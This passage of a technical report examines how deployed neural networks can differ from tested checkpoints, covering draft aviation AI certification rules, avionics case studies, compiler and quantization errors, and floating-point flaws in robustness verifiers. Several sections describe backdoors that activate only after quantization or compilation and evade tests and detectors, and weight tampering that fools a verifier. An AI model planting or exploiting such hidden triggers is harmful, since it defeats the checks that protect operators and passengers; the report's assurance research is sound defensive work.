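Much then depends on the tolerance. In the earlier example of a network that answers "yes" when its result is above zero, quantization moved the result from −0.46 to 0.3, a change of 0.76. With a tolerance of 0.1, the quantized network would have to go back to the first V, but with a tolerance of 1 it could stay in the second, even though it had reversed an answer. Even a tolerance of 0.1 would not prevent every reversal, because it allows 0.05 to become −0.05. Engineers validating the tolerance under IMP-02 therefore need to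 know how often the network's results fall close to zero.

The W also limits the work a later change requires. If a manufacturer moves an approved model to a new processor, IMP-01 to IMP-11 apply again, but the earlier work on data and training still counts. If the manufacturer adopts a newer version of the training framework, the training objectives apply again too.

If a manufacturer uses a commercial or open-source model that comes ready to run and that its supplier has verified on a target platform, EASA drops IMP-01 to IMP-05 but keeps IMP-06 to IMP-11. However, the buyer may never see the checkpoint, and would then need the supplier's records to show that nothing important changed between the checkpoint and the delivered model.

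### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised models trained offline. Supervised models learn from examples that come with the right answers, and offline training ends before the model enters service. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover more techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Developers of large language models commonly use reinforcement learning, so the first issue would not cover those models.

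Manufacturers may not use the standard above Level C. EASA also will not accept machine learning in Level A or B items at first, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed even on initial guidance for those levels. As a result, DO-178C's Level A rule on untraceable code will not apply to any of these networks. Engineers will have to compare the deployed model with its checkpoint but will not have to account for branches the compiler added to the code that runs it.

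The first issue also leaves out information security. This may not matter much for accidental faults, such as a rounding error or a faulty converter, because they arise independently of the choice of tests, and a large and varied test set has a fair chance of exposing them. But an attacker can choose a fault that the tests will miss.

Suppose someone has planted a quantization-triggered backdoor in a network that detects obstacles on a runway. The checkpoint works properly, but the quantized model misses any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof. If none of 10,000 test images contains the pattern, the quantized model's outputs can match the checkpoint's on all of them. Adding sensor noise or fog to the images is unlikely to produce the pattern. The manufacturer could therefore meet IMP-08 to IMP-10 in good faith and still install the backdoor.

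EASA's robustness objective for the checkpoint includes adversarial test cases, in which testers go beyond the requirements and search for inputs that make the model fail. Its entry for the deployed artifact, IMP-10, mentions edge cases and inputs from outside the intended operating conditions, but not adversarial cases. Testers who followed the two entries literally would search for the backdoor before quantization had activated it.

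The concept paper has a separate section on information security. In July 2025 the standards committee approved a security subgroup, whose first task is to identify which concerns the existing standards do not cover. EUROCAE's page *WG-114* lists a draft report on the subject with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Where the drafts stand

The committee has twice missed its target date for publishing ED-324. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the date for the first public version. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments for the committee to address, and the target moved to June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, due by 31 December. Once it is published, the FAA and EASA will still have to recognize it, as they did DO-178C.

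EASA is meanwhile writing regulations based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. On 10 November 2025 it published a draft for public comment, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), but had not published it as of September.

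EASA is also revising the concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human involvement. EASA took comments until 12 August. On 5 December, its page *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed the issue as a proposal.

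The FAA has started with individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a Level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The agency wants manufacturers to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. EASA's objectives also include tests of the deployed system, so the two regulators differ mainly in emphasis, but the FAA's position is closer to DO-178C, which requires testing the executable.

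Carmakers have a comparable document in ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers verification and validation of the AI system, as well as confidence in the frameworks and software tools that developers use to build it. A carmaker can therefore treat a converter or quantizer as a tool whose reliability needs justifying, as an avionics manufacturer does under tool qualification. EASA's IMP objectives concentrate instead on what each transformation did to the model.

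## Two trials with airborne networks: a runway sign reader and a helicopter weight estimator

Under the draft rules, manufacturers would have to show that a deployed network behaves like its checkpoint, but could choose how to show it. Two research teams have applied the rules' objectives to their own networks. A team led from the Technical University of Munich built a system that reads airport signs and tested the trained networks instead of the executable. Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA ran a helicopter weight estimator on an avionics processor and measured how much its outputs differed from the checkpoint's.

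### Testing the network instead of the executable

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds and reads signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. The system could warn the crew, or brake automatically, when a taxiing aircraft is about to cross a holding position without clearance. The team assigned the system to Level C.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) had already explained why Level C is harder for a network than Level D. It treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because the network's arithmetic is specific enough to write code from. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and this becomes a problem at Level C because DO-178C sets objectives for low-level requirements there but not at Level D. To address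 this, the team ran two different networks side by side, each developed to Level D, with a monitor that blocked the output when they disagreed. The networks had different architectures, training frameworks and developers, and were trained on images from different flight simulators.

The team then analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They report that they met 14 directly, covered four on testing executable code with tests of the network model, and justified five by the architecture. In their detailed table, however, only four are justified by the architecture, and the team left the fifth, on data and control coupling, out of the study. They also attribute the objectives to DO-178C and DO-330, the standard on tool qualification, but the three that don't come from DO-178C come from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development.

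Two of the four executable-code objectives require the program to comply with its low-level requirements and to be robust with respect to them. The other two require correct test procedures and results. Dmitriev and colleagues name a suitable method, back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same inputs through the network model and the executable and compare the outputs. The team did not run these tests, reasoning that putting a network on target hardware is not significantly different from deploying ordinary software. That is a good reason to expect that a manufacturer could run the tests by familiar means, but it doesn't show that the executable would pass them. A faulty exporter or a different image-resizing routine could change the executable's outputs without causing any test of the network model to fail.

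The monitor might catch some of these errors, since a translation fault would probably affect only one of the two networks, but its comparison is loose. Both networks must report the same kind of sign, and the boxes they draw around it must share at least 32% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 33% and pass. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and a stricter one would have blocked more correct outputs.

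### Three options for the target

The Airbus and ONERA team started from the usual avionics rule, which is to verify on the target computer unless there is an argument that evidence from elsewhere still holds there. Valot and colleagues consider three options:

- **Repeat all the verification on the target.** If a property has been lost, the engineers have to find out why and correct the implementation.
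- **Reproduce the training framework bit for bit.** If the outputs are identical, the evidence carries over.
- **Bound the difference.** Data scientists verify that the checkpoint meets its requirements with some room to spare. Implementation engineers then show that the deployed network's outputs stay close enough to the checkpoint's not to use up that room.

The third option, which the team chose, also makes the work easier to divide, because the implementation engineers need only some inputs, the checkpoint's outputs and the permitted difference. They don't need the true answers, so in principle they could compare the two networks on large amounts of unlabelled flight data, which is much easier to collect than labelled data.

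### Four levels of replication

How far the outputs differ depends on how much of the calculation the two networks share. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, using real numbers | Number formats, order, rounding |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is out of range | Order of operations, approximations |
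| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential | Rounding that depends on the compiler and the processor |
| SL3 | The registers, instructions and rounding mode | Nothing, so the outputs are identical |

At SL0, the expression ab + cd + ef is just a sum. SL1 specifies that the numbers are 32-bit floating point. SL2 also specifies that the program adds the first two products together before adding the third. SL3 also specifies whether the processor uses a combined multiply-and-add instruction and whether intermediate results stay in registers that hold extra digits.

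An ONNX file describes a network at roughly SL0. Anyone who implements it has to decide the details the file leaves open, and their choices will rarely match the training framework's exactly. Matching at a higher level takes more work but leaves a smaller difference between the implementation and the trained network, so the checkpoint needs less margin.

### From a requirement to a margin

For a single input, let δ be the checkpoint's error (its output minus the true value) and let ε be the deployed network's output minus the checkpoint's. The deployed network's error is then δ + ε, and its size is at most |δ| + |ε|.

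Suppose the requirement is that no error in the test set may exceed R, and the checkpoint's largest error is M. If ε never exceeds a margin E in either direction, the deployed network's largest error is at most M + E. It meets the requirement whenever

E ≤ R − M

For the weight estimator, R is 1.0 and M is 0.55, which leaves a margin of about 0.45. (These figures are on the network's own output scale, not in kilograms.)

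The same reasoning applies to the mean absolute error, which is the average of |δ| over the test set. Adding ε to each error raises this average by at most E. The checkpoint's mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, so the margin is 0.017. This is cautious because it allows for every output moving by the full margin in the harmful direction.

The tightest margin comes from R², a score that compares the network with simply guessing the average weight every time. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true weights, so a perfect network scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The checkpoint scores 0.841 and has to score at least 0.83. Since

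(δ + ε)² = δ² + 2δε + ε²

the mean squared error rises by the average of 2δε + ε². The ε² part is at most E². For the other part, Valot and colleagues use 2E times the size of the bias, which is the average of δ with positive and negative errors cancelling out. The resulting margin is 0.008, the smallest for any of their eight metrics, so they apply it to the whole network.

This last step understates the worst case, because the differences between the deployed network and the checkpoint can have the same signs as the checkpoint's errors, even when those errors average to zero. For example, if a checkpoint's errors on two inputs are +0.05 and −0.05, its bias is zero. If the deployed network moves the first output up by 0.01 and the second down by 0.01, the errors become +0.06 and −0.06, and the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036. This increase of 0.0011 is larger than the formula's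 maximum of 0.01² = 0.0001.

A safe formula replaces the bias with the mean absolute error, in which positive and negative errors don't cancel. The weight estimator's bias is −0.017, so a margin of 0.008 permits mean squared error to rise by 0.008² + 2 × 0.008 × 0.017 = 0.000336. With the mean absolute error of 0.053 instead, a margin E keeps within the same rise if E² + 2 × 0.053 × E ≤ 0.000336, so E can be at most about 0.003.

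Classifiers need a different calculation, because their accuracy depends on which class gets the highest score. If every score can move by up to a margin E, a correct answer is certain to stay correct only if it leads the runner-up by more than 2E. An answer with a lead of 0.1 will stay correct if E is 0.04, but may not if E is 0.06. Engineers can try a series of margins, calculate the worst accuracy each would allow, and choose the largest margin for which that accuracy is acceptable. For object detectors, they do the same with the coordinates of the box corners.

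### The weight estimator on an avionics processor

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so operators estimate it by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and err on the heavy side. A better estimate would help terrain-warning systems and let operators calculate more accurately when parts need replacing.

The network that Airbus Helicopters tested estimates the weight from 20 flight measurements at 16 successive moments. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. The team trained it in the Keras framework with 32-bit numbers and exported it to ONNX, but none of the code generators they considered for ONNX supported the LSTM operation. So they rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool that generates C code, and compiled the result without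 optimization for the T1042, a PowerPC processor for embedded systems. It is easy to make a mistake when rebuilding a network by hand, so the comparison with the checkpoint is more useful here than it would be for a purely automatic conversion.

The team compared outputs on 4,288 test samples. They then tested a second, simpler network, which estimates mechanical loads on a helicopter, in the same way, using 2,000 samples and a margin of 0.015. The table gives the largest difference from the checkpoint and the team's verdict in each case. In the format names, FP means floating point, INT means integer, and the number is the number of bits. BF16 is a shortened form of FP32.

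| Format and machine | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load estimator (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006, pass | not reported |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| FP32, T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT16, server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14, server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| BF16, server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
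| INT12, server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| INT10, server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

On the T1042, the largest difference is more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin of 0.008 and about 4,000 times smaller than the corrected margin of 0.003. Switching to 64 bits hardly brings the outputs any closer, because the reference is the 32-bit checkpoint, including its rounding errors. FP16 and BF16 take up the same memory, but FP16 keeps 11 significant bits and BF16 keeps only eight, which is enough of a difference that FP16 passes and BF16 fails.

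With the corrected margin, INT14 and INT16 still pass for the weight estimator. It is unclear whether FP16 does, because its largest difference is close to the margin and is printed to only one significant digit, as 0.003.

Only the 32-bit versions ran on the T1042. The team tested the shorter formats on an Intel server, using an ONNX runtime they had modified. The INT16 version passed, which is evidence that 16-bit integers are precise enough for this network, but any 16-bit program for the avionics processor would still need its own comparison.

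A network that fails by exceeding the margin on one input can also still meet all eight requirements, because the margin assumes the worst about every sample. The BF16 version differs from the checkpoint by at most 0.02, and its R² may well be above 0.83. An engineer could calculate the R² directly, since the true helicopter weights for the test set are known. This would apply the first of the three options to one metric.

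The load estimator's results appear to be inconsistent. Valot and colleagues mark BF16 and INT14 as failing, although the printed difference for each is 0.01, which is below the margin of 0.015. They probably cut off digits instead of rounding, since elsewhere in the same results they give 0.03 − 0.0003 as 0.029, where rounding would give 0.030. A real difference of 0.017, for example, would then be printed as 0.01 but exceed the margin. The printed figures are not precise enough to confirm this. Under the corrected formula, however, both formats fail whether the team rounded or cut off digits, because this network's bias of −0.0003 and mean absolute error of 0.033 reduce the margin from 0.015 to about 0.0034.

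### What the test set says about other inputs

All these figures are maximums over a finite set of inputs, so they place no logical limit on what happens for input number 4,289. An engineer has to add an assumption to make any claim about that input.

One could assume that the test samples are independent and come from the conditions in which the network will be used. If none of n such samples exceeds the margin, then by a standard result the true rate of exceeding it is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 4,288 samples, this is about seven in 10,000. That rate may be tolerable for a Level C function, but the bound doesn't limit how far the margin is exceeded. The assumption may also be too generous, since samples from the same helicopter or flight resemble each other. The bound also gives no protection against a fault that somebody has planted for an input outside the test set.

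Another argument relies on what engineers know about rounding. For the 32-bit network to exceed the margin of 0.008 on a new input, its rounding errors would have to be more than 10,000 times larger than on any of the 4,288 samples, which is hard to imagine without an overflow or similar breakdown. For INT14, they would only have to be four times larger. Both formats have a "Y" in the team's table, but I would trust the 32-bit network much more than the INT14 one on an unfamiliar input.

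 The difference between the two is a matter of engineering judgement, and a pass mark doesn't record it.

Valot and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is the same weakness they object to in EASA's objective IMP-08. They write that they used the test set to sample the checkpoint "for the sake of simplicity". For future work, they propose either a sound proof that the difference never exceeds the margin or a limit on the probability of exceeding it, which might require an input sampling method designed for the purpose.

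Proofs of this kind exist for small networks. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) presents a tool that bounds the difference between a network and its quantized version for every input in a region. The tool goes through both networks layer by layer and calculates a range for the difference between each pair of corresponding values. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool translates the problem into equations and inequalities that an optimization program can solve exactly. In one small example, with two inputs that can each take three values, the largest possible difference is 0.067.

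Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons. Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen input, and the method is for networks without the LSTM's feedback from one step to the next. Larger networks are a problem for exact methods generally. Verifying a network's properties is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

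### A redesign for exact agreement

The helicopter team later changed its approach. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) require the deployed network's outputs to be identical to the trained network's, which is the second of the three options. They could require this partly because they had redesigned the network. The new version reads 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, half a second apart. Inside the LSTM, they replaced the usual functions with a clamp, which turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The clamp needs only comparisons, whereas one of the functions it replaced needs an exponential, which software libraries may approximate differently.

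The engineers tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, options and number format. Eight produced matching outputs on the whole test set. The ninth, a 32-bit version for the T1042, did not, because the compiler had used a combined multiply-and-add instruction. When they chose a stricter compiler option that disables this instruction, the outputs matched.

A margin of 0.008 would almost certainly have let that discrepancy through, probably without harm. But if the outputs must be identical, any mismatch, however small, shows that the two programs calculate differently, and engineers can look for the cause. However, four of the eight matches involve 16-bit integer versions, which can't in general reproduce a 32-bit network's output exactly, so the reference for them was presumably also a 16-bit version. Matching that reference doesn't measure what was lost in going from 32 bits to 16.

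The comparison again covers only the test set, now 2,110 samples. But two programs that perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding agree on every input, so a disagreement on any sample would show that the operations, order or rounding differ. The comparison could still miss a fault that appears only at values the samples never reach, such as an overflow.

Valot and colleagues use interval bound propagation to prove that the network's calculations cannot overflow. This method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and a layer multiplies them by 0.5 and −0.2 and adds the results, the sum must lie between −0.2 and 0.5. Repeating this for every layer gives limits that hold for all permitted inputs, and the engineers check that the chosen number format can represent them. The clamps keep the ranges from growing.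 The proof does not show whether the estimated weight is right.

The team used statistics to estimate the network's accuracy on new flights. The mean error on the test set was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight. After recalculating it for 10,000 random resamples of the test errors, the team concluded with 99% confidence that the mean error across all flights in the intended conditions is below 2%, within their limit of 3.15%. This bound applies to the average, so individual estimates can be much worse, and it depends on new flights resembling those in the test set. A companion paper by Mechouche, Valot and Fabre, *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, describes a way to monitor whether incoming flight data stays within the domain the network was designed for.

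The two teams disagree about how to classify the network's weights. Valot and colleagues store them as a parameter data item, DO-178C's term for a file that affects what a program does without changing its executable code. This lets them retrain the network and replace only the file. In their 2021 analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled this out, because DO-178C requires manufacturers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, and they considered that impossible for a large network. Valot's team limits the total size of the weights and shows that the code is robust for any file within the limit. This answers part of the objection, but a retrained network that won't overflow could still get every helicopter's weight wrong, so the engineers would have to repeat the accuracy tests for each new file.

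## Compiled neural networks: small numerical differences and changed decisions

The helicopter engineers controlled their network's arithmetic closely enough to get identical outputs. Most developers leave the arithmetic to a deep learning compiler, which rearranges the calculation to make it faster. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether such a compiler can change a network's decisions even when the compiler works as intended.

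### Three kinds of equivalence

Chen and colleagues, from Columbia University and the University of Southern California, define three standards that a compiled network might meet. Let M(x) be the original network's scores for an input x, one per class, and C(x) the compiled network's scores.

- Semantic equivalence means that M(x) = C(x) for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence means that the same class gets the highest score for every possible input, though the scores themselves may differ.
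- Observable decision equivalence means that the same class gets the highest score for every input that somebody has tried.

Testing alone can establish only the third, because it covers a finite set of inputs.

Even a network with two operations can fail the first standard. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first operation multiplies the input by 0.1 and adds 0.3, and the second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1:

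((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

TVM, an open-source deep learning compiler, fuses the two operations into one and works out the new constants in advance:

0.1x + 0.2

When x = 1, the two formulas round differently in 64-bit floating point. The original network adds 0.1 and 0.3 to get 0.4, then subtracts 0.1 and gets 0.30000000000000004. If the compiler calculates its new constant in the same arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998, and adding 0.1 gives 0.3. The results differ by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The compiled version is more accurate here, but the developer's test results came from the original network.

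### A hundred images and no changed decision

Chen and colleagues measured how large such differences become in real networks. They compiled three image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) for an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran 100 randomly chosen test images through the original and the compiled network.

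The scores differed in every combination, so none of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence. The largest deviation in each combination was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The highest-scoring class never changed, so all 18 compiled networks met the third standard on the images tested.

This test was almost certain to give the result it did. If no score moves by more than 10⁻⁶, the decision can change only when the two highest scores are within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each other. If, for illustration, the gap between those scores were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, only about one image in five million would be close enough, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none.

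The team therefore looked for near-ties. They took the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and compiled them unmodified with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted each image until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed which score was higher. They found inputs whose class changed for 31 of the 100 models.

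The effect held across many variations of each image. The team replaced the less important pixels with random values and counted a model only if the remaining pixels still changed its decision at least 80% of the time. For one model, they could randomize 25,373 pixels. The figure of 31 is a minimum, because a failed search does not show that a model has no such inputs, and the team tried only one compiler on one kind of hardware.

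How much a changed decision matters depends on the use. When a network scores two dog breeds almost equally, its original answer was nearly arbitrary, and little is lost if compilation reverses it. If the classes are "runway clear" and "runway blocked", a sensible design would not act on a lead of 10⁻⁶. The result casts more doubt on the test than on the models. Agreement on 100 random images had seemed to show that compilation did not change decisions, and for at least 31 popular models that conclusion would have been false.

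Besides changing near-tied decisions, compilation can activate a backdoor deliberately planted in a model. Chen and colleagues prepared models with a backdoor that had no effect before compilation and that four detection methods missed. After an unmodified compiler had processed the models, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

### When the compiler is wrong

All these differences came from compilers that were working as intended. Compilers also have bugs, which can produce errors of any size. The more serious bugs for a deployed model are those that produce a wrong result without warning, because a crash at least alerts the developer.

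*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a large search by Google for such bugs in XLA, the compiler that prepares networks for its AI chips, TPUs. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases. The researchers generated new ones, partly with teams of AI agents that also drafted the repairs. The search has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review. The vast majority of the fixed bugs gave wrong results silently.

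In one bug, a program writes a value to position 5 of a 300-position array, and the compiled code also overwrites position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 different values, so positions 5 and 261 received the same number. In another, a program truncates 1.75 to 1 and then keeps a running total of four copies, which should go 1, 2, 3, 4. The compiler dropped the truncation, so the total began 1.75, 3.5.

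A third case shows that testing a network in pieces can miss a fault. The program rounds numbers to 16 bits and subtracts the results from the originals to measure the rounding error. The XLA compiler had fused these steps into one block and skipped the rounding, so every measured error was exactly zero. When engineers split the block to inspect the intermediate values, the rounding came back and the fault disappeared, so only a test of the intact block could reveal it.

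Bugs like these have reached users. One Google customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update. The new tests had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the fix was not yet in place. According to InfoQ (2025), a hidden bug in the XLA compiler affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks in 2025. The bug was in approximate top-k, an operation that picks out the highest-scoring candidates.

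Some bugs depend on what the program did earlier. Deep learning compilers save compiled code and sometimes reuse it when they shouldn't. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch bug in a program with one function that adds its inputs and another that multiplies them. The program calls the addition function with 6 and 3 and correctly gets 9. It then calls the multiplication function with the same numbers and gets 9 instead of 18, because the compiler has reused the code for addition. A test that called only the multiplication function would pass.

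In another bug in the study, a compiled PyTorch model kept using its old weights after the program had loaded new ones. This bug is closer to the problem of evaluating one model and running another. A developer comparing two checkpoints in one session could have tested the first checkpoint twice without noticing.

Researchers outside Google have run several other searches for compiler bugs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, looked only for silent errors. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) focused on the parts of compilers that optimize the network.

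| Search | What the testers looked for | Bugs | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cano and colleagues | Mainly silent errors in XLA for TPUs | More than 142 fixed | The vast majority |
| Ge and colleagues | Errors that depend on earlier calls, in four frameworks | 117 detected | At least 35 |
| Li and colleagues | Silent errors in PyTorch's compiler | 23 confirmed | 23 |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | Errors in optimization | 42 confirmed | Up to 6 |

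The share of silent errors ranges from about 14% to 100%, mostly because the testers were looking for different things. Google's team steered its AI agents away from crashes, which are easier to find, so its figure is weak evidence of how common silent errors are.

Li and colleagues examined 138 high-priority user bug reports about PyTorch's compiler from the year to April 2025 and found that 57 of them, or 41%, concerned wrong outputs with no error or warning. Crashes were only slightly more common. An earlier study of other deep learning compilers found a share of 26%. Both figures may be too low, since people can report only the errors they notice. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

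Automated testing does not yet catch silent compiler bugs reliably. Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on a set of known silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler, and the five together found only 33.8% of them.

### Proofs in the wrong arithmetic

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that no test has tried. For image classifiers, researchers most often try to prove robustness. A network is robust at an image if it assigns the same class to every image within a chosen small distance. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof, and it is sound if it never declares a network robust where it isn't. But most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network calculates in floating point.

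Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof that a network is robust. They verified networks with MIPVerify and ran them using five methods, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, then searched within the range of changes covered by the proof for an image that the running network classified differently. They found one in 82 of 320 cases. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

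MIPVerify itself calculates in floating point, so its own rounding could explain some of these failures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ruled out that explanation by using a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and has itself been formally verified. For each image, it checks whether

lead > L × ε

Here, the lead is the winning score minus a rival's score, ε is the permitted distance, and L is an upper limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. If L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the lead must exceed their product, 0.6. A lead of 0.6000001 passes, but a rounding error slightly larger than 10⁻⁷ could bring it below 0.6.

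Murray found false declarations of robustness for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. A search around ordinary test images found no false declarations at the usual distances of 0.14 to 0.3. L is normally larger than the actual rate at which the lead shrinks, which leaves more than enough room for rounding error.

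An attacker who can choose the weights can eliminate this margin. Murray altered the three networks so that their rounding errors became much larger while their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The verifier, which does not account for rounding, still reported them as robust. For the altered colour-photograph classifier, 370 of these reports (7.9%) were false.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead, with an allowance for the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere within the permitted distance. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every declaration that the searches had shown to be false. It also rejects some that may be true, though relatively few except on the colour-photograph classifier. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, but did not prove the Python program that applies the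 theory, so anyone who relies on the check has to trust that the program implements the theory correctly.

### The same network on different machines

Rounding also depends on where the network runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as mathematics, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a particular machine runs it. To show how far the two can diverge, they built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier whose behavior depends on the number format or the order of additions.

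One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten. The weights and software were the same in both runs, but changing the batch size changed the order of additions. An evaluator who used batches of ten would have approved a network that misclassified almost every image when given them one at a time.

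Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. Every configuration missed the dependence on number format, which is a serious failure in practice because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in common use. Every configuration also missed one of the three networks that depend on the order of additions. This failure is less alarming, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried, and only some untested order would change its behavior.

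They say a proof would hold if the machine always performed the operations in the same order and the verifier followed that order with the same precision and rounding. An avionics team with one processor and one fixed program could meet this condition, but it would be much harder for an online service that groups users' requests into batches of varying size.

Another option is to verify the C code that carries out the network's calculations, including their rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that this is possible in principle, but that even the most successful tools failed on a large majority of the benchmark's problems. This method also doesn't check the object code that a compiler produces from the C code.

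### More bits do not always mean more robustness

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order, because integers add up to the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantization to bring a network and its verifier into agreement. Suppose that every activation and every weight is a multiple of 0.1. Each exact product, and each sum of products, is then a multiple of 0.01. If the hardware's error is always below 0.005, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact answer. For example, a computed value of 0.3706 becomes 0.37.

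The proof then has to be about the quantized network, since a proof about the original may not carry over. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that using more bits can make a quantized network less robust.

In one example, a small network chooses between two classes by comparing their scores. The first score should be 3 for every input, and the second equals the input. Rounding during the computation makes the first score 4 if the network keeps one binary digit after the point, 2 if it keeps two, and 3 if it keeps three. Suppose the input is 1.5 and an attacker may change it by up to 1, so the second score can reach 2.5. The network is robust to this attack with one digit or three, but not with two, because the second class can then win by 2.5 to 2.

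Larger networks behave similarly near the limit of their robustness. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports properties that hold at some bit widths and fail at others in an erratic pattern. These properties probably barely held or barely failed, so any small change could reverse the outcome. A developer who has verified an 8-bit version therefore can't assume that the result holds for a 4-bit version, or even for a 10-bit one.

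Verifying each version separately takes a lot of computation. Giacobbe and colleagues built a verifier that follows the integer arithmetic exactly and used it on a digit classifier with 890 neurons. Finding an attack took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that a general form of the verification problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

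The exact method found problems that checks needing less computation had missed. On the digit classifier, conclusions drawn from the original network were wrong more often as the number of bits fell, and acceptable robustness required more bits than one would expect from the accuracy figures. For a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest gap it could produce between two students who were identical except for gender. The gap was already substantial in the original network, and it widened as the quantized version used fewer bits.

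## Quantized language models that behave differently from the checkpoint that was tested

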